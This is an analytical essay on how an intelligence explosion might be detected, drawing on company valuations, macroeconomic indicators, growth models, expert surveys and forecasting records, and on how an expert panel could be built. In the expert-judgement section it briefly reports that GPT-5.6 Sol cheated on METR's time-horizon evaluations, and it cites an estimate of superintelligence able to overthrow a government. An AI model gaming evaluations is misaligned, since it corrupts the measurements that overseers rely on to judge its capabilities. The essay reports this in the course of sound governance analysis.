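Anthropic's earlier valuations allow a better test, because they cover the months when progress in its models seems to have sped up. Investors valued the company at $380 billion in February 2026, $965 billion in May and $1.5 trillion at the November offer price. Its annualised revenue was $9 billion at the end of 2025, $30 billion at the end of March, about $45 billion in May and $80 billion at the end of October. If revenue grew at a steady rate in the first quarter, investors paid about 24 times annual revenue in February, 21 times in May and 19 times in November. Revenue therefore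 grew slightly faster than the company's value, which roughly quadrupled. The multiple of a growing company usually falls, so investors may still have been pricing in something dramatic. But there was no warning in the valuations that wasn't already in the revenue figures, and there was none in the public market before 19 November, seven months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

This is one company over nine months, and markets might do better once more AI developers have publicly traded shares. They would still be trading largely on what the companies chose to publish. (Interest rates reflect expectations about the whole economy and are a separate test.)

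### Whether it is a bubble

All these figures may measure enthusiasm, and there is enough evidence to take that possibility seriously. Epoch AI found that hyperscalers' capex was growing about 70% a year and their operating cash flow only 23%, so that on trend capex would exceed operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. In that quarter Amazon, Google and Meta all spent more than their operations brought in. Rijo (2026) reports in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* that Alphabet's capex was 121% of its operating cash flow, and that it sold $12.4 billion of stock and $28.7 billion of notes. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) cites a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consultancy Bain, which concluded that after they had invested in AI, "the value didn't arrive".

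The hyperscalers remain profitable, and Anthropic's revenue rose 47% in the third quarter. Epoch AI thinks financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the leading companies' computing power, since institutional investors will lend if established suppliers take on part of the risk. The suppliers' backing is less reassuring than it may seem, because they profit from the construction. Google, for example, is both an investor in Anthropic and one of its largest suppliers of compute.

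But a panel doesn't have to decide whether this is a bubble, because investors can overpay or pay a fair price for a technology whether or not it is improving itself. The bubble objection is a good reason not to tie a trigger to capex or share prices, but it isn't evidence against a feedback loop.

A crash in AI investment could hide the start of an intelligence explosion. Alphabet expects its servers and networking equipment to last about six years, so most chips would still be usable after companies cut spending on new ones. Rents would fall as demand fell, and a developer with some cash left could run more experiments for the same money. If its AI systems were already doing most of the research, a software-driven explosion could start while investment figures were falling.

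## What can macroeconomic indicators show?

The third kind of evidence on MacAskill's list covers the economy as a whole, including output, productivity, interest rates and the division of income. Governments collect most of these data, so AI companies can't withhold them. But AI research is a small part of the economy, so its pace could double without visibly changing any national total. AI progress shows up in most macroeconomic figures only when other businesses use AI to produce more.

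### Nordhaus's tests

In 2017 the economist William Nordhaus, who won a Nobel prize the following year, derived tests from growth theory for whether such a change was under way. Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, uses "singularity" for a point after which improvements in computing make the economy grow ever faster. He puts it at growth of more than 20% a year. His model has two inputs:

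output = F(A × K, L)

K is information capital, such as computers and software, A is its productivity, and L is labour, which stands in for everything else. The outcome depends on σ, this time the elasticity of substitution between information capital and labour across the whole economy. If σ is below 1, better computers eventually stop mattering because scarce labour limits production. If σ is above 1, businesses keep replacing labour with information capital as the capital improves. More output then produces more of that capital, and growth rises without limit.

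With a constant workforce, information capital that improves by 10% a year and a σ of 1.25, growth takes off after about 70 years. It passes 20% a year when capital's share of national income reaches about 80%.

The next table gives Nordhaus's six tests and his results for the United States. The last column comes from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, a regularly updated tracker based on some of these tests.

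| Sign of an approaching singularity | Nordhaus, 2017 | Stanford tracker, 1 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| σ above 1 | Ambiguous; close to 1 | Dropped as hard to estimate regularly |
| Productivity growth rising | Negative; it peaked in the 1950s | Neutral |
| Capital's share of income rising | Positive; up nearly 0.5 points a year since 2000 | Strong evidence |
| Capital growing faster than output | Negative | Dropped because the expected direction is unclear |
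| Information capital a rising share of all capital | Positive, but over 100 years from dominance | Three measures: one strong, two mild |
| Unrecorded gains from computing, visible as faster productivity growth in other industries | Negative | Dropped for lack of regular data |

Nordhaus extended the two positive trends in a straight line. On that projection, capital's share would reach 80% around 2100, give or take 20 years, and information capital would take more than a century to dominate. He concluded that the singularity was not near.

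Extrapolating a straight line is a poor way to date an event that is sudden in the model. In the usual form of such a model, capital's share divided by labour's share is proportional to (AK/L)^((σ−1)/σ). For capital to go from 40% of income to 80%, that ratio has to rise sixfold. This takes almost 7,800 times as much effective capital per worker if σ is 1.25, but only 36 times as much if σ is 2. The date depends just as much on the pace of improvement. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022. At that rate it grows 36-fold in three years and 7,800-fold in seven and a half. These aren't forecasts, because AI chips are still a small part of all capital, but Nordhaus's estimate of a century depends heavily on improvement continuing at its old pace.

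A participant in *Are we approaching the singularity?*, an online discussion of the paper, similarly thought that it relied on fairly limited short-term data and on strong assumptions about what technological change would look like, but still counted its tests as evidence against an early singularity. That conclusion seems right given what was known at the time.

### The 2026 update

Stanford tracks 12 indicators. It added output growth, interest rates, energy use and others to the three tests it kept. On 1 July 2026, it rated two indicators as strong evidence of an AI-driven transformation, four as mild evidence and six as neutral. Overall, it found "no decisive evidence".

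The ratings compare each indicator with its own past. Stanford fits a trend to data up to 2019, usually from 1997, and simulates the values one would expect if the indicator had stayed at its 2010 level. A reading above 80% of the simulations counts as mild evidence, and one above 95% counts as strong. If nothing had changed since 2010, one would expect two or three of the 12 indicators to be rated mild or strong by chance, but six were. However, a trend that began before modern AI and continued also counts as evidence. This is how both strong ratings arose, for capital's share of income and for the share of software and research in business assets, so neither points to a break caused by AI.

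Stanford Digital Economy Lab rated real interest rates (interest rates after inflation) neutral in its June version and mild in July, with an identical explanatory note. A small move across a cut-off can change a rating, so a panel that counted ratings would have to decide whether such a change was meaningful.

It is also unclear which indicators to use. Nordhaus expected capital to grow faster than output as the singularity approached. Stanford thinks this could happen at first, but that each unit of capital would eventually produce more, so the ratio of capital to output would fall. A threshold based on a rising ratio could then give the wrong signal at the most important time.

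The most relevant indicator for a hardware-driven explosion is the network-adjusted capital share, which covers the whole supply chain. Stanford found it flat or slightly falling in electronics.

Productivity is more contested. In February, Fortune (2026) reported claims of an AI-driven productivity revival. Stephen Brown of the consultancy Capital Economics noted that output in information and communication technology rose in the third quarter of 2025 while employment there fell, and concluded that AI was contributing a lot. Stanford's July ratings show no break in productivity growth for the economy as a whole. One sector can improve quickly without moving the national average much, so both findings can be true. A confirmed revival would show that businesses were using AI productively, but they could do that with models that had stopped improving.

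### How fast is explosive growth?

Forecasters often define the economic effects of advanced AI by a growth rate. Davidson (2021), in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, asks whether the world economy could grow by 30% a year, ten times its average of about 3% since 1900. A draft report by Ajeya Cotra, then Davidson's colleague at the funder Open Philanthropy, had earlier defined transformative AI as AI that drives growth in world output to about 20–30% a year.

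The AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed comparing doubling times of world output rather than using a single growth rate. As AI Impacts reports his definition, a takeoff is slow if output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Similarly, an eight-year doubling should come before the first two-year doubling.

| | Average growth a year | Time to double | Multiple of today's growth |
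|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 3% | 23 years | 1 |
| Four-year doubling | 19% | 4 years | 6 |
| Nordhaus's singularity | 20% | 3.8 years | 7 |
| Davidson's explosive growth | 30% | 2.6 years | 10 |
| One-year doubling | 100% | 1 year | 33 |

Christiano's comparison distinguishes slow takeoffs from fast ones and was not designed to identify when a takeoff begins. A panel could apply it only after world output had doubled in four years or less.

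The essay *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* uses an example to show how long growth figures take to respond. It assumes that AI can replace human work perfectly, so total output is human output plus AI output, and that AI output triples every year. The next table gives the yearly figures, with human output held constant.

| Year | AI output at the end of the year, as a share of human output | Growth in total output over the year |
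|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| 2 | 3.7% | 2.4% |
| 3 | 11% | 7% |
| 4 | 33% | 20% |
| 5 | 100% | 50% |
| 6 | 300% | 100% |

Total output does not quite double in the four years before year 6, so this barely counts as a fast takeoff. Growth does not pass 30% until year 5, but by the end of year 6 AI produces three-quarters of total output. AI output grows at the same rate throughout, and the economy accelerates only because AI makes up a growing share of it. Even a large rise in GDP growth would therefore not show that AI progress had sped up.

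*Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* objects to all such definitions, partly because AI could bring about a point of no return well before growth accelerates. This is a serious problem for MacAskill's plan because the convention has to meet while people can still change the outcome.

### Why growth may respond late and then suddenly

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models how automation feeds back into the economy. AI workers produce goods, and the extra output pays for more computing power, which runs more AI workers. AI workers also do research that improves software, chips and other technology, and progress in one field helps the others. In the model, growth becomes explosive if these loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding new ideas.

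In their baseline, automating 13% of tasks in every sector is enough. Automating 8% doubles the economy's long-run growth rate. The effect is convex, meaning that each further percentage point of automation adds more than the last. A simplified version shows why. Suppose each 1% of extra output leads, through the loops, to another b% of output, which leads to more in turn. The total effect is then 1/(1 − b) times the original one. Raising b from 0 to 0.5 doubles growth, from 3% to 6%. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 brings growth to 30%, and at b = 1 there is no limit. (This is an illustration, not their model.)

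A trigger set at 30% GDP growth would therefore go off only when the feedback was already close to explosive. A 6% trigger would go off earlier, but in the baseline the economy would already have more than three-fifths of the automation it needs to become explosive. A country can also grow 6% for a year or two while recovering from a recession.

The figures in the last two paragraphs describe long-run growth, which takes time to reach. Davidson and colleagues say that an economy just past the threshold might need many decades before growth becomes explosive. In another of their calculations, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere produce a singularity within six years. GDP growth could look ordinary at first in both cases. The share of tasks automated would be a better early indicator, particularly in computing hardware research, where automating a task contributes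 about ten times as much toward explosive growth as automating one in the production of final goods.

The 13% is surprisingly low because the baseline leaves out bottlenecks. It assumes that more AI work can always make up for slow progress in tasks that only people can do. If it can't, adding AI workers achieves less and less, and growth slows. Davidson and colleagues consider such bottlenecks important, but show that explosive growth remains possible if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. The model is more useful for explaining why growth might respond late than for setting a threshold.

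### Publication and adoption lags

Official statistics add a further delay. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis publishes its first estimate of quarterly GDP about a month after the quarter ends, then revises it over the next two months and again in later years. These revisions have changed the first estimate of annualised growth by an average of a little over one percentage point, up or down. Errors in GDP also affect quarterly labour productivity, which is output divided by hours worked. In the tripling example, AI's whole contribution in year 1 would be smaller than a typical revision.

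In the earlier timing example, AI progress reaches twice its starting pace nine and a half months after full automation. Even if GDP responded immediately, which is unrealistic, the first estimate for a full quarter at the higher pace would arrive around month 13 or 14, when progress would be more than three times as fast as at the start. Any careful panel would want a second quarter's figures, which would arrive around month 16 or 17, shortly before progress reached ten times its starting pace. Stanford's tracker would take longer still because it compares one-year averages.

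Businesses also have to adopt the technology. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) cites Census Bureau survey data showing that a quarter of US businesses use AI, including more than 60% of computing and publishing firms. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, no more than before. AI models improved greatly during the year these surveys cover.

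Adoption figures also overstate how much of the economy AI affects, because a company counts as a user even if few of its staff use AI for long. According to The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, generative AI was involved in 5.7% of US working hours by mid-2025, up from 4.1% in late 2024. If AI had doubled what people produced in those hours, it would have raised total output by less than 6%, spread over the years in which people adopted it. The share has probably risen since, but the example shows how AI could make its users much more productive without causing a large jump in GDP growth.

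Adoption may speed up if AI agents become easier to deploy than earlier software was. But the rest of the economy would still lag behind AI companies, whose staff get each new model first.

### Interest rates as an early signal

Interest rates avoid most of these delays because they depend on what people expect. Markets set them every trading day, and nobody revises them afterwards. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, examine how financial prices could be used to forecast transformative AI. The reasoning fits a standard formula:

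r = ρ + γg + x

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, g is the expected growth of consumption, γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, and x is the yearly risk of extinction. If people expect to be much richer soon, they have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, so r rises. They also have less reason to save if they expect AI to kill everyone, which raises r too. A high rate could therefore signal an explosion whether investors expected it to go well or badly.

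In an earlier forum post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish pointed out that real interest rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low. They said this could mean either that transformative AI was unlikely within that time or that markets were badly underestimating it. A panel would face the same choice and couldn't settle it from the interest rate alone.

Low rates are also compatible with a fair chance of an explosion. Suppose γ = 1 and investors see a 10% chance that growth will jump from 3% to 30% in five years and stay there. Averaging over the two outcomes in the formula raises the yield on an inflation-protected bond that pays everything at the end by only about 0.8 percentage points if it matures in ten years, and about 0.35 points if it matures in 30. The increases are small because the payment would be worth so little to people in the explosive future that nearly all the bond's value comes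 from the ordinary one. If the jump were due in 12 years, the ten-year yield, which Stanford uses, would not change at all.

Many other things can move yields by 0.8 points, including government borrowing, central bank policy and heavy borrowing for data centres. The borrowing for data centres could raise interest rates even if AI never improved itself.

The economic reasoning is also open to dispute. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can take different forms, so its link to interest rates is unclear. For example, if much of the growth came as new medical treatments, people might save more to afford them, which would push rates down. Few people would probably respond to a risk of extinction by running up debts, since they would have to repay them if they survived. Economists can build such effects into their models, but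 then the size of the expected change in rates, and possibly its direction, depends on the model.

A sharp, unexplained rise in real interest rates would be a good reason for a panel to meet and examine evidence from inside AI companies, but not to halt AI development automatically. The other macroeconomic indicators change too late to serve as a trigger, and a panel should not treat normal figures as evidence that no intelligence explosion has begun. The later indicators can confirm an intelligence explosion in MacAskill's broad sense, a transformation of technology on the scale of the industrial revolution, and AI companies would find that confirmation hard to dispute. However, the convention he proposes should meet long before such confirmation is available.

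## How reliable is expert judgement on this question?

Benchmarks, company data, spending and economic statistics can conflict, so MacAskill leaves the decision to a panel of experts. People can weigh conflicting indicators, which a formula does badly. They can also notice things that nobody planned to measure. For example, when METR's staff saw GPT-5.6 Sol cheating, they declined to rely on any of its time-horizon estimates, which ranged from 11 hours to more than 270. Whether an automatic trigger set at 100 hours fired would have depended entirely on how METR scored the cheating.

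How well experts do this can partly be tested, and Anthropic has tried something close to MacAskill's arrangement on a small scale.

### Sixteen people and one threshold

In February 2026 Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed a threshold in its safety policy, roughly the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher. Its automated tests produced conflicting results. On a suite of small research tasks, Opus 4.6 scored 0.613, just above the 0.6 that the suite's designer had judged equivalent to an entry-level researcher. It made low-level chip code run 427 times as fast, well above the 300-fold speedup used to represent 40 hours of expert work. But on 45 hard software problems, which Anthropic uses to check for a lower level of ability, it solved 21.24 on average, just short of the required half.

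Anthropic decided that most of these tests no longer helped, so it asked 16 technical employees whether Opus 4.6 would more likely than not be able to replace an entry-level researcher after three months of improvements to the software and tools around it. The company included people from infrastructure and maintenance because the heaviest users of AI may have jobs that are unusually easy to automate. It did not decide beforehand how many would have to say yes.

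Eleven said this was unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought Opus 4.6 could already do the job. Several of these last five had given other answers that were hard to reconcile with this view, for instance that the model probably couldn't handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that each had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection.

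In its risk report that month, Anthropic wrote that "none of the participants" believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold, and it put the risk of a catastrophe from automated research at "very low". Anthropic was less confident in the document it had published with the model, where it described itself as in a "gray zone" and called the case for ruling out the threshold more tenuous than for any previous model. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the safety policy had the final decision, so the 16 participants were advisers without a vote.

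"None of the participants" was also wrong, according to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), because one of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". In fact, 15 people thought the chance was below 50% and one had not said. METR treated the miscount as a significant issue in its original review and expected Anthropic to correct it.

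The answer options were a bigger problem. The lowest was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who thought the chance was 45% had to give the same answer as one who thought it was practically zero. All 16 employees could have put the chance at 40% and the result would still have been 16 noes, so that result can't show that the risk is very low. METR suggests adding an option such as "below 1%" or letting people write in their own percentage.

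METR also thought the wording might have encouraged low answers, because the key question appeared in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied a higher risk. METR saw summaries of these conversations and found no sign of strong pressure, but one-sided follow-up is a problem even without pressure. If Anthropic's account is right, up to five of the 16 respondents had misunderstood the question or changed their minds on reflection. Some of the other eleven might have revised their answers in the opposite direction if Anthropic had followed up with them too.

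METR considered the small sample a minor issue. Even 16 clear "no" answers from a random sample would be statistically compatible with about one in six of the technical staff disagreeing. The 16 also gave very different estimates of how much the model increased their own productivity, ranging from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%.

Despite all this, METR agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a whole field of research. So Anthropic's staff were probably right, which is some evidence in favour of expert judgement. But a panel deciding about a new model could not wait for months of public use. METR began its review on 6 March and published it on 8 May. By then Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview, a more capable model that the review doesn't cover.

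A panel could also be asked the wrong question and answer it correctly. METR points out that AI progress could speed up enormously even if people still chose the direction of research. Anthropic's staff could then truthfully say that no model could do the whole job. In the same February report, Anthropic estimated, with low confidence, that its models had been improving at a fairly steady exponential rate for about a year. That may have been correct at the time, but two months later its own data showed the jump at Mythos.

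METR's review looks more like the work of a panel than the survey does. A small group from outside the company read confidential documents, questioned the staff who wrote the report, listed its disagreements one by one, and found an error. The case therefore supports using outside experts with good access more than it supports polling employees.

### Company researchers and academics

Opinions vary more outside a single company. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports 40- to 60-minute interviews with 25 researchers, held in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the rest came from other businesses and nonprofits. The interviewers invited 182 people and found ten of the 25 through professional contacts and recommendations, so the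 percentages don't describe the field as a whole, and the reasons people gave are more useful than the counts. One person developed the themes for the analysis, and Claude classified some of the answers.

Twenty of the 25 interviewees considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI systems could recursively improve themselves. Seventeen described a similar sequence, in which AI first helps with programming, then takes over parts of research, and finally does all of it. Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path through gradual improvement, while academics more often thought progress would require conceptual breakthroughs. In 16 interviews, people cited technical limits as a reason to doubt that growth would be explosive, and 11 brought up computing power. Fifteen distinguished between coming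 up with research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected coming up with ideas to be harder for AI.

Interviewees attributed the split between companies and universities partly to where people work. A researcher who had left a frontier company described watching one argument against rapid progress after another turn out to be false. Academics spoke of a culture that rewards criticism, and one said that anyone who raised the subject risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". People who already believe in rapid progress are also more likely to leave a university for an AI company, and companies have a reason to exaggerate to investors. If these explanations are right, a panel's verdict could depend heavily on how many seats each group gets. Adding members from the same background would not make the panel much more reliable, though it would look more authoritative.

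Nationality might matter too. Interviewees familiar with Chinese AI research said that scepticism about an intelligence explosion was widespread in China in 2025, though Field and colleagues had very little data on this. If a convention is meant to include China, a panel drawn mainly from Silicon Valley would struggle to gain acceptance.

The interviewers also asked what would change people's minds. One company researcher named a 40-hour time horizon and guessed that it was about five doublings away. At the researcher's assumed rate of four months per doubling, AI would have reached it in spring 2027. GPT-6 Astra reached it by November 2026. A researcher at a nonprofit said that an AI training a small language model with very little human help would be a meaningful sign. GPT-5.6 Sol has since done the last stage of such work, the post-training of another OpenAI model. Neither event has ended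 the argument. People can easily decide afterwards that a milestone meant less than they had thought, so panel members should write down in advance what would persuade them.

### The forecasting record

MacAskill wants the panel to act when an explosion is clearly near, so its members would have to forecast as well as judge the present. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose participants included specialists and superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records on mostly geopolitical questions. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and the AI specialists 8.6%, that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which happened in July of that year.

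The institute's later panel, LEAP, made similar mistakes. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scores LEAP's forecasts alongside several others. Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and was more optimistic about AI than most members on the first two questions in the table.

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
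| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers in late 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

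Superforecasters and the general public were furthest off. AI experts did better but still underestimated the pace of AI progress, while leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. According to Todd, you would have done well to assume that whatever these leaders promised within six months would take six to 18 months. This is awkward for anyone designing a panel, because the people with the best record also had the largest financial stake.

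The record covers only about 18 months of fast progress, though, and anyone who habitually predicts fast progress will look good over that period. Earlier experts erred the other way, by expecting progress too soon. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) includes Herbert Simon's 1965 claim that within 20 years machines would do any work a man can do, and Marvin Minsky's 1970 claim that a machine with average human intelligence was three to eight years away. A panel therefore can't correct its judgement by always adjusting in the same direction. Forecasters have also done better on some questions than on others. Most rightly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

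One of Todd's explanations for the errors also applies to a panel. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. This is usually a good way to handle uncertainty, but panel members who did it at every apparent break in a trend would be late to recognise a real acceleration.

Judging whether AI progress has already sped up should be easier than predicting when it will, so the forecasting record is only indirect evidence of how well a panel would recognise a start. The record is more worrying for questions about the future, such as the one Anthropic asked its staff about the next three months.

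### How far apart experts were in November 2026

Better evidence doesn't necessarily lead informed people to agree quickly. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes a large change of mind over three months. Earlier in the year, Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. By 13 November, Patel expected AI as good as the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within a couple of months, and AI as good as the best experts in every field by 2030. Patel's reasons included AI's progress in fields with checkable answers and METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had sped up.

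In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel, who had been a prominent sceptic, recalls arguing for a year and a half that current models are less productive because they lack basic learning abilities. A reader who used AI at work every day objected that nothing there resembled what the essay described. Patel replied that it was naive to think a system like GPT-6 could automate all office work. The two may disagree less than it seems, since AI could automate AI research while most office workers noticed little change.

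*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) summarises a debate Patel hosted between the researchers Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo. Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Kokotajlo expected superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Christiano, another researcher, saw a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year.

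Suppose these three formed a panel and their forecasts were about roughly the same event. If the panel had to act once a majority gave at least a 25% chance of an explosion before 2029, it would act by two votes to one. Christiano's estimate for the next year alone is above 25%, and an estimate for a longer period can't be lower. If the rule required 50%, the result would depend on how much Christiano's estimate rose when the period was extended to 2029. The same three people could therefore reach either verdict without changing their beliefs, and if they voted without agreeing on a probability first, the result wouldn't show why.

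Median dates also make the disagreement look larger than it is. Someone who expects full automation in 2040 can still think there is a one-in-five chance of an explosion within about two years. Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that their probabilities did not differ hugely, and that society needed a serious plan in either case. A panel might therefore agree that governments should meet, even if it was still far from agreeing that an explosion had begun. Since MacAskill's threshold exists mainly to bring about such a meeting, it may be better to ask a panel whether governments should meet.

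### Who would sit on the panel

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked experts from government, business, universities and civil society how thresholds for advanced AI should work. Researchers from the Centre for the Governance of AI, the OECD and Oxford ran the survey in autumn 2024, and 166 of the 379 people they invited responded. Participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree), though many skipped some.

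| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | +1.54 |
| Accredited third parties should verify whether a system exceeds a threshold | +1.28 |
| Panels of stakeholders should set thresholds | +1.08 |
| State bodies should verify | +0.89 |
| AI companies should verify | +0.79 |
| Governments and AI companies should set thresholds together | −0.03 |
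| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

The stakeholder panels in this survey would include governments, AI companies, academics, civil society and people affected by the risks, making them broader than MacAskill's panel of leading experts. They would set the threshold, but the survey participants preferred accredited outsiders to judge whether AI had crossed it. It makes sense to separate these jobs because how much danger should trigger a pause is partly a question of values, on which AI researchers have no special authority. They are, however, well placed to judge whether a model can do a researcher's work.

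Participants from private companies were less supportive of requiring a company to notify an independent public body when a model exceeds a capability threshold. Their average score for this idea was 0.5, compared with 1.33 among everyone else. Schuett and colleagues estimate that the true gap is between about 0.3 and 1.35 points. It could come from self-interest, or from knowing more about the burdens of such rules. The survey did not cover whether thresholds are a good tool. Many of the participants would also be natural candidates for the panels they favoured.

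Conflicts of interest are hard to avoid because the people who know the most about automated AI research mostly work for the companies doing it, and many own shares in them. If crossing the threshold meant a pause, they could lose money by admitting that AI had crossed it. But before a company sells shares, its staff might gain from making its AI sound close to an intelligence explosion. Because the bias could go either way, a panel couldn't correct for it by always adjusting insiders' judgements in the same direction.

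A panel without company insiders would lack information it needs. Of the 20 interviewees who gave Field and colleagues a clear view, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research for internal use. An academic on the panel might then have to judge a system that no outsider had used. People who have recently left a company know more than academics, but they may still own shares in it, and their knowledge goes out of date within months.

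Outside reviewers can have conflicts of interest too. When METR reviewed the February report, Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the whole review. Anthropic did not use this right and removed nothing, but a reviewer that needs a company's permission to publish and its goodwill for future access is not fully independent. METR wants future agreements to let companies remove only sensitive information. A company can also decide not to request a review. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, part of the company's governance, could have requested an outside review of the August risk report but had not.

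A sensible compromise would be to have company researchers serve as non-voting witnesses who hand over data, demonstrate unreleased models and answer questions. The voting members would have no financial interest in AI companies and could publish their conclusions without anyone's permission. Standing committees that rule on events in other fields also have to manage conflicts of interest, but rarely do a few companies hold so much of the relevant evidence.

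Banning shareholders from a panel would still leave members with reputations to protect. Kokotajlo and Erdil have publicly predicted when AI will reach certain levels, and either might find it hard to vote for a verdict that proved the other right. Excluding everyone who has made a public forecast would remove many of the people who have thought hardest about the question. A panel could instead publish each member's probabilities at every meeting, so that outsiders could see who had changed their mind and, eventually, who had been right.

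## How do other bodies declare that something has begun?

Economists, health officials and geologists have had to decide whether a large change had started, often from conflicting indicators. Two AI companies agreed, for a while, to let experts judge when artificial general intelligence had arrived. These are the closest precedents for MacAskill's panel, though only the health officials' procedure was designed to prompt urgent action.

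### Dating recessions

In the United States, the accepted dates of recessions come from a committee of economists at the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private research organisation. NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Procedure* describes how it works. The committee looks for the month in which economic activity peaked before a decline that was deep, widespread and lasted more than a few months. It relies mainly on six monthly series:

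- personal income, leaving out government transfers;
- jobs on company payrolls;
- employment as measured by a survey of households;
- consumer spending;
- sales in manufacturing and trade;
- industrial production.

The committee has no fixed rule about which data series to use or how to weight them. Robert Hall, who chaired it for 46 years, writes in *The business cycle dating process* that the basic problem with a formula is that different indicators turn at different times. For example, the committee dated the end of the 2007–2009 recession to June 2009, although payroll employment kept falling for another eight months.

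Judgement proved useful in 2020. The downturn that began that February lasted only two months, normally too short to count as a recession, but the committee counted it because it was so deep and widespread. The committee also used weekly claims for unemployment insurance, which it normally gives little weight and which a formula written in 2019 would probably have left out. The claims showed a collapse in employment that the monthly figures for March had missed, because those figures covered the period around the 12th, before most of the layoffs.

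The committee is slow, however. The next table compares its announcements with the dates on which the recessions ended.

| Peak | Announced | Delay in months | Recession ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1980 | June 1980 | 5 | July 1980 |
| July 1981 | January 1982 | 6 | November 1982 |
| July 1990 | April 1991 | 9 | March 1991 |
| March 2001 | November 2001 | 8 | November 2001 |
| December 2007 | December 2008 | 12 | June 2009 |
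| February 2020 | June 2020 | 4 | April 2020 |

The recessions of 1990 and 2020 were already over when the committee announced them, and the 2001 recession ended in the month of the announcement.

Most of the delay comes from waiting for data. The Congressional Research Service's *What is a Recession and Who Decided When It Started?* points out that statistics take time to compile, and that ordinary monthly swings make a change of trend hard to see at first. The NBER's Business Cycle Dating Committee waits until it has enough data to avoid major revisions, and it has not changed any date since its creation in 1978. Its deliberations can be quick. According to the NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcement December 1, 2008*, the members held a conference call on Friday 28 November and announced the following Monday that economic activity had peaked almost a year earlier.

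Announcing a recession late does little harm when nobody needs the announcement in order to act. James Poterba, then NBER's president and a committee member, said of the 2008 announcement, "This doesn't provide new information on where the economy is at this moment" (The Harvard Crimson, 2008). Congress had already passed tax rebates that February, and in 2020 it passed its main relief law more than two months before the committee announced a recession.

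An AI panel that worked the same way would be nearly useless as a trigger. The committee has taken a little over seven months on average to announce a peak. In the earlier timing example, by the time a panel with that delay announced that the pace of progress had doubled, the pace would be about ten times what it was at the start. Even with the four-month delay of 2020, it would be more than three times the starting pace.

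The AI panel would also have a harder problem. In a recession, quantities that were rising begin to fall. An intelligence explosion would be a change in the slope of something already rising steeply, which takes more data to distinguish from noise.

The committee's standing would also be hard to copy. NBER's president appoints the members, and no law makes their dates official. NBER published its first dates in 1929, and the Commerce Department began printing them, without endorsing them, in 1961. People trust the committee largely because it has a long record and nothing to gain from any particular date. A new AI panel would have no such record and might make only one important decision.

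### A formula instead of a committee

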